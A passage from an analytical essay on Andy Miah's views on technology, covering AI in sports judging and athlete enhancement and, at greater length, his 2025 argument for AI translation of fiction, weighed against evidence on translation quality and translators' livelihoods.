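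Miah became an academic adviser to the federation in 2018, but there is no sign that he worked on the guidelines. The guidelines fit his view that audiences want a human contest, and go further than he did by trying to define what would spoil it. They are recommendations, and a tournament organiser would have to adopt them and find a way to detect violations.

### Enhanced athletes and automated judges

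Miah hadn't changed his mind about enhancement. "There is no natural athlete," he told KUST Review (2024), in an article published the same month as the one on Paris. His case for enhanced athletes answers the question of whether a performance still counts as the athlete's own once technology has altered her body. An automated judge doesn't raise that question, because the diver performs the same dive whether a person or a machine scores it. She needs to know whether the score is right, how to challenge it and who is responsible for a mistake.

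Miah's defence of enhancement relies heavily on adult choice. That argument doesn't help much with AI judging, because an athlete who could, at least in principle, refuse a genetic modification can't choose her judge. His habit of comparing new technologies with accepted ones is more useful. Human judges get tired and may favour their own country's athletes, and sports already rely on photo-finish cameras, so objecting that AI is a machine isn't enough. But the comparison leaves out how errors spread. A diving panel has several judges and the rules discard the most extreme scores, which limits the damage one bad judge can do. If every competition uses the same AI system, its mistakes affect them all.

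AI that advises athletes while they compete is much closer to doping. By Miah's own standard of personhood and choice, it may be harder to defend than gene doping. A cyclist who follows an AI's instructions through an earpiece gives up part of the decision about when to attack, while one with extra red blood cells still makes that decision herself. Miah has not drawn this conclusion, though his remark about technology that de-skills sport suggests it.

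Automated reporting raises the question of who checks the people in charge, and so does enhancement. Miah has long wanted sport to permit doping under medical supervision, with athletes properly informed of the risks. But he criticised the Enhanced Games, a competition that allows athletes to use drugs banned elsewhere. In *Why did The Enhanced Games flop?*, he wrote that so much was bad about the event that it did not correspond to his arguments or to the world he imagines. He thought the more pressing issue was who was behind it, and he distrusted organisers who called the rest of sport corrupt. Under the supervised system he wants, independent reporters would be needed to find out whether doctors were telling athletes the truth.

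## AI translation, work and robots, 2025 to 2026

Miah turned from sport to literature in *Translating fiction* (Miah, 2025), published on The Conversation on 8 January 2025. He wrote it in response to a Dutch publisher's plan to translate novels by machine, and it is his fullest argument about AI and creative work.

### The Dutch publisher's trial

In 2024, the American publisher Simon & Schuster bought Veen Bosch & Keuning (VBK), the largest book publisher in the Netherlands. That November, The Bookseller's *Dutch publisher owned by Simon & Schuster to trial using AI* (2024) reported that VBK would use AI to translate some of its books into English. According to Publishers Weekly's *Dutch Publisher's AI Translation Plan Sparks Industry Concern*, the trial covered fewer than ten titles, all commercial fiction. VBK chose books whose English rights it had not sold and did not expect to sell,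 asked the authors for permission, and planned one round of editing.

Miah mentions none of these details in his article, though the choice of books helps his case. If no English-language publisher wants a novel, an AI translation of it doesn't directly take a commission away from anyone. But he also presents the plan as an early move into one of humanity's most remarkable achievements, the expression of complex feelings in words, even though VBK had deliberately left out literary novels. The writers' organisation PEN America complained in *Concern Over Reported Artificial Intelligence Use to Translate Books* that separating commercial from literary fiction showed how little publishers appreciate the art of translation.

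VBK does not appear to have reported how the trial went, so the trial is not evidence for either side. A journalist could not reach the company in spring 2025, and no later account seems to show whether the translations were published, who edited them or how many people bought them.

### Why Miah thinks withholding AI would be worse

Miah's argument rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can learn every language, so readers depend on translations.
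2. It is an injustice when people miss out on literature because of the languages they read.
3. AI can reduce this exclusion by translating books that would otherwise never find a translator.

Miah concludes that AI translation is "more morally problematic to withhold than to allow". He introduces this as an argument "we might advance", so he may be less committed to it than his conclusion suggests.

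The claim about injustice needs more support than Miah gives it. An English reader who never sees a Slovenian novel misses something, but it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged her. The case is stronger for writers, because a Bulgarian novelist has far less chance of finding readers abroad than an English one, however good the book is. According to Publishers Weekly's *In Europe's Translation Markets, English Dominates, Japanese Grows, AI Disrupts*, translations from English make up 50% to 70% of translated titles across most of Europe, while direct translations between smaller languages such as Slovenian and Bulgarian are "almost non-existent".

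Another of Miah's examples shows the injustice more clearly. Asylum seekers arriving in a new country have used earbuds made by the technology company MyManu that translate speech in real time. Someone who can't understand an official's questions may lose much more than someone who misses out on a good novel, but a mistranslation could also do her much more harm. Miah has a professional interest in the earbuds because MyManu is his partner on a current project.

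The choice between withholding AI and allowing it leaves out the option of paying more human translators. In The Markup's *Are AI Models Advanced Enough To Translate Literature?* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender points out that publishers could translate more books by spending more on translation. There is demand for translated books. The Star's *In Britain, readers fuel a boom in translated fiction* (2026) reports that sales of translated novels in Britain rose 36% in three years, while fiction sales overall levelled off. Miah could reply that a boom in popular titles won't pay for translating a book with a few hundred likely readers, and that AI may well be the only realistic option for such a book.

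### The comparison with genetic science

Miah writes that debates about every new technology centre on what people stand to lose, and that the debate about AI resembles the recent history of genetic science. He adds that when technology meddles with culture, it can seem that something "even more fundamental than DNA" is at stake. His comparison describes how people react and doesn't show that their fears about genetics or AI are mistaken.

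Miah draws no closer link to his ethics of enhancement, so the following resemblances are interpretation. His remark that human translators also miss nuances and make errors recalls his habit of comparing a new technology with accepted practice. Wider access to literature resembles the cultural capital from which he derived the idea of biocultural capital, although reading a novel doesn't alter the body.

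The main difference from enhancement is who makes the choice. In VBK's trial, the publisher chose the technology and the authors gave permission, but translators had no say, even though they could lose work if the trial succeeded.

### When the argument holds

Suppose two publishers each commission ten human translations a year and pay €6,000 for each. Both then start using AI. The numbers in this example are invented.

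| | Publisher A | Publisher B |
|---|---|---|
| AI translations of books that nobody would have translated | 40 | 5 |
| Human commissions replaced by AI | 2 | 8 |
| Fees that translators lose | €12,000 | €48,000 |
| Fees lost for each new book | €300 | €9,600 |

Publisher A's readers gain 40 books, and Miah's argument is a good reason to publish them. It is not a direct reason to replace the two human translations, because readers would have had those books anyway. Publisher A could still publish the 40 books and have human translators do those two books, unless it needs the €12,000 it saves to pay for the new ones.

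The argument is much weaker for Publisher B. Its readers gain only five new books, and translators lose €48,000. Human translators could have translated all five for €30,000, so it is hard to claim that AI was the only way to make them available.

VBK's plan looks like Publisher A's without the replacements, while HarperCollins France is closer to Publisher B. According to 404 Media's *HarperCollins Will Use AI to Translate Harlequin Romance Novels*, the company planned to put its Harlequin romances through a machine translation system and have freelancers correct the results. French translators' groups said it was telling its existing translators that machines would replace them in 2026. According to Publishers Weekly, the company defended the plan by saying that sales were falling and it needed to keep the price at €4.99. Low prices also help people get books, so Miah's argument has some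 force here, but the publisher would have to show that the alternative was fewer romances and not just a smaller profit.

The example covers only one year and leaves out slower effects. Miah himself warns that AI could undermine the economics of human translation even if publishers used it only for books that would otherwise go untranslated. Cheap AI editions might draw readers away from other translated novels, or give publishers a reason to offer lower fees. Ian Giles, chair of the Translators Association at Britain's Society of Authors, said in Publishers Weekly's *Taylor & Francis to Translate Books into English Using AI* (2025) that translators who still had work were already struggling to raise their prices.

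### How good AI translations are

The example also assumes that each new AI translation is worth having. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, tested this with 15 avid readers and 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese that already had published English translations. Two AI agents translated about the first 8,000 words of each novel, with repeated rounds of review and revision. The agents' subscriptions cost $400 for the whole experiment.

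Each reader read both versions of two openings without knowing which was which, then compared them again after a day's break in passages of about 300 words.

| Measure | Human translation | AI translation |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, whole excerpt (30 comparisons) | 19 | 11 |
| Preferred, short passages (772 comparisons) | 522 | 250 |
| Words marked as poor, per 1,000 | 43 | 101 |
| Ratings showing clear willingness to read on | 66% | 54% |

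The preference for human translation was statistically significant for short passages but not for whole excerpts. The AI translation also varied more in quality within a book. Results differed greatly between novels, and for one, readers chose the AI version in 88% of passages. After reading both versions, readers identified the AI translation in only 17 of 30 cases, little better than guessing. In 28 of 30 cases, they believed the version they preferred was the human one.

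Without the AI version, a novel that has no other translation would remain untranslated. More than half of the ratings showed that readers would happily continue with the AI version, which supports Miah's case for translating neglected books. The same results count against replacing a translator who already has the job, since readers would usually get a worse book. VBK planned to have someone edit its translations, which might narrow the difference in quality.

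The readers judged how well the English worked and did not check it against the original. A fluent translation can still be inaccurate. In 2023, according to The Markup, the translator Russell Scott Valentino gave ChatGPT part of a Bosnian short story to translate. ChatGPT's draft described a dark-skinned character as "Black", although the setting suggested that the character was Jewish or Romani. Valentino thought the draft was serviceable, but an editor who didn't know the region would probably have missed the mistake.

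Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, looked for a trade-off between the two qualities in 106 novels from 16 languages. They measured fluency by how closely the grammar of a paragraph resembled that of novels originally written in English, and scored faithfulness to the source with a program called COMET-KIWI. More fluent paragraphs tended to score slightly lower for faithfulness. The pattern appeared in human translations and in Google Translate's, but was weaker for the small language model they tested.

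These correlations were tiny, at about −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words and close to zero for longer ones. COMET-KIWI's reliability for literature is also doubtful. When Ferstler and colleagues tried it on their novels, it gave the AI translations higher scores, but their readers did not prefer them. So the study provides little evidence about whether a particular AI translation is faithful enough to publish.

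Miah's argument matters most for smaller languages, where there is less evidence. The European report that Publishers Weekly describes includes a small test in which ChatGPT-4 translated a Slovenian poem into Zulu and then into English. The result was "a new poem", without the original's cultural and political meaning. The test is weak evidence about what AI can do today, because the model is now old and each of the two translations could add errors.

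A bigger worry is which languages companies choose to serve. In November 2025, Amazon launched Kindle Translate, a tool for self-publishing authors that translated between English and Spanish and from German into English. These languages already have large markets, and the report predicts that such tools will widen the gap between dominant and smaller languages. Miah may be right that AI can reduce exclusion, but it won't do so if companies serve only the languages that already have many customers.

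Lesan AI, which builds translation systems for Amharic and Tigrinya, takes a different approach by having native speakers digitise newspapers and books to provide better data. Its co-founder, Asmelash Teka Hadgu, told The Markup that poor performance in some languages comes from how developers allocate resources. On this view, fair access through AI needs deliberate investment, just as human translation does.

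The translator Liesl Yamaguchi objects more sharply that "a bad translation is worse than no translation" because it uses up the rights and the money, and publishers then see no need for a good one. She translated *The Unknown Soldier*, a Finnish war novel, after an earlier English version that critics thought was poor. That version dates from the 1950s, long before AI, and a better one eventually followed, so a bad translation does not always prevent a good one. Authors could reduce the risk by licensing AI translations for only a few years, after which another publisher could commission a new one.

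### Translators' livelihoods and augmentation

Miah concedes that if AI replaces human translators, we lose their craft and their understanding of other cultures. Many translators had precarious incomes before AI arrived. In a 2022 survey by the Authors Guild, nearly two-thirds of American literary translators said they had earned less than $10,000 from literary translation in the previous year. Liebreks (2025) spoke to twelve literary translators in the Netherlands and Flanders for *De positie van literair vertalers (1)*, and only one could live on translation full time.

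In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, more than a third of translators reported losing work to generative AI. The figure relies on translators' own judgement of why a job disappeared, and it doesn't show how much income each lost. The survey also predates much better systems, so the share may be higher now.

Miah's answer is augmentation, which means using AI to help people do their jobs rather than to replace them. He suggests that translators could refine AI models, improve the accuracy of the results and choose which books to translate. These tasks are useful, but they are mostly supervising and selecting. Someone who became a translator because she loves writing sentences might not feel that AI was helping her do her own work.

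About half of the translators who spoke to Liebreks already used AI in a way that fits the word "augmentation" better. They asked it for pun ideas or lists of specialist terms, but never gave it whole passages to translate. They were much less happy with post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. Everyone who had tried it said it took longer than translating the text themselves, and publishers often paid less because they assumed part of the work was done.

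Some translators have had better experiences. Peter Breum, who has worked for the AI translation company Nuanxed, told The Markup that five hours of post-editing achieved as much as ten hours of translating, for similar or slightly better pay. Steve Anderson, who has also worked for Nuanxed, said its software could cut the time needed to translate a book from several months to several weeks. But he had once corrected a poor machine draft without such software, and thought it probably took at least as long as translating the text himself. The quality of the tools may therefore explain part of the disagreement. These accounts are far too few to show which experience is typical.

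It also matters whether translators choose to use AI. A translator who asks a chatbot for a pun can ignore the answer, but one who accepts a post-editing contract has to work from the machine's draft. In the Society of Authors survey, 8% of translators said they used generative tools because a publisher or other client had asked them to. Miah's proposal would be stronger if it let translators decide when AI was useful and protected their fees when they used it.

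Augmentation also depends on a future supply of skilled translators. One of the Dutch translators warned that beginners learn little from post-editing, though they are the most likely to accept it. The European report predicts that machines will replace average translators and leave the work to those with above-average skills, which it calls "not bad at all". But excellent translators usually start out as average ones, and they need paid work while they improve.

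Miah's suggestion that translators help refine AI models raises the question of who owns their work. Boekmanstichting (2025), a Dutch research institute for culture, reports that the Dutch authors' union was considering legal action after hundreds of writers and translators complained that their work had been used without permission. In 2017, Rich and Miah proposed a bill of rights to stop companies exploiting patients' data. Translators could reasonably ask for something similar, but the 2025 article doesn't propose it.

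### Talks and broadcasts on work, robots and digital twins

On his website, Miah introduced the article *Artificial Intelligence is now translating fiction* by asking what the subject means "for the future of humanity". The article is about books and jobs, and doesn't discuss whether machines might one day succeed humans. Three of his other appearances came closer to such questions, but the published information about them doesn't include his answers.

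A digital twin is a virtual copy of a person or object. In the BBC World Service documentary *Me and my digital twin* (Boddington, 2024), presenter Ghislaine Boddington explores having an AI version of herself that would advise her, look after her health and perhaps live on after her death. The programme first aired on 30 November 2024, before the translation article. Its published outline lists Miah as an interviewee but doesn't quote him.

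On 18 February 2025, Miah gave a keynote called *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* at Manchester City Council's Leadership Summit (Miah, 2025). The University of Salford's record has no summary of the talk, so it doesn't show whether he also recommended augmentation to the council's leaders.

In June 2025, Miah was a guest on "Robots", the first episode of the Audible comedy podcast *Future Tense*. Chortle's *Futuristic new podcast from Richard Ayoade and Warwick Davis* (2025) gives the launch date as the first Thursday of that month. According to the episode description in Miah's *Future Tense on Audible*, the two hosts debate whether being replaced by technology is terrifying or "a welcome retirement plan". The description doesn't give Miah's opinion. In 2026, he returned to sport with a post on AI at the football World Cup.
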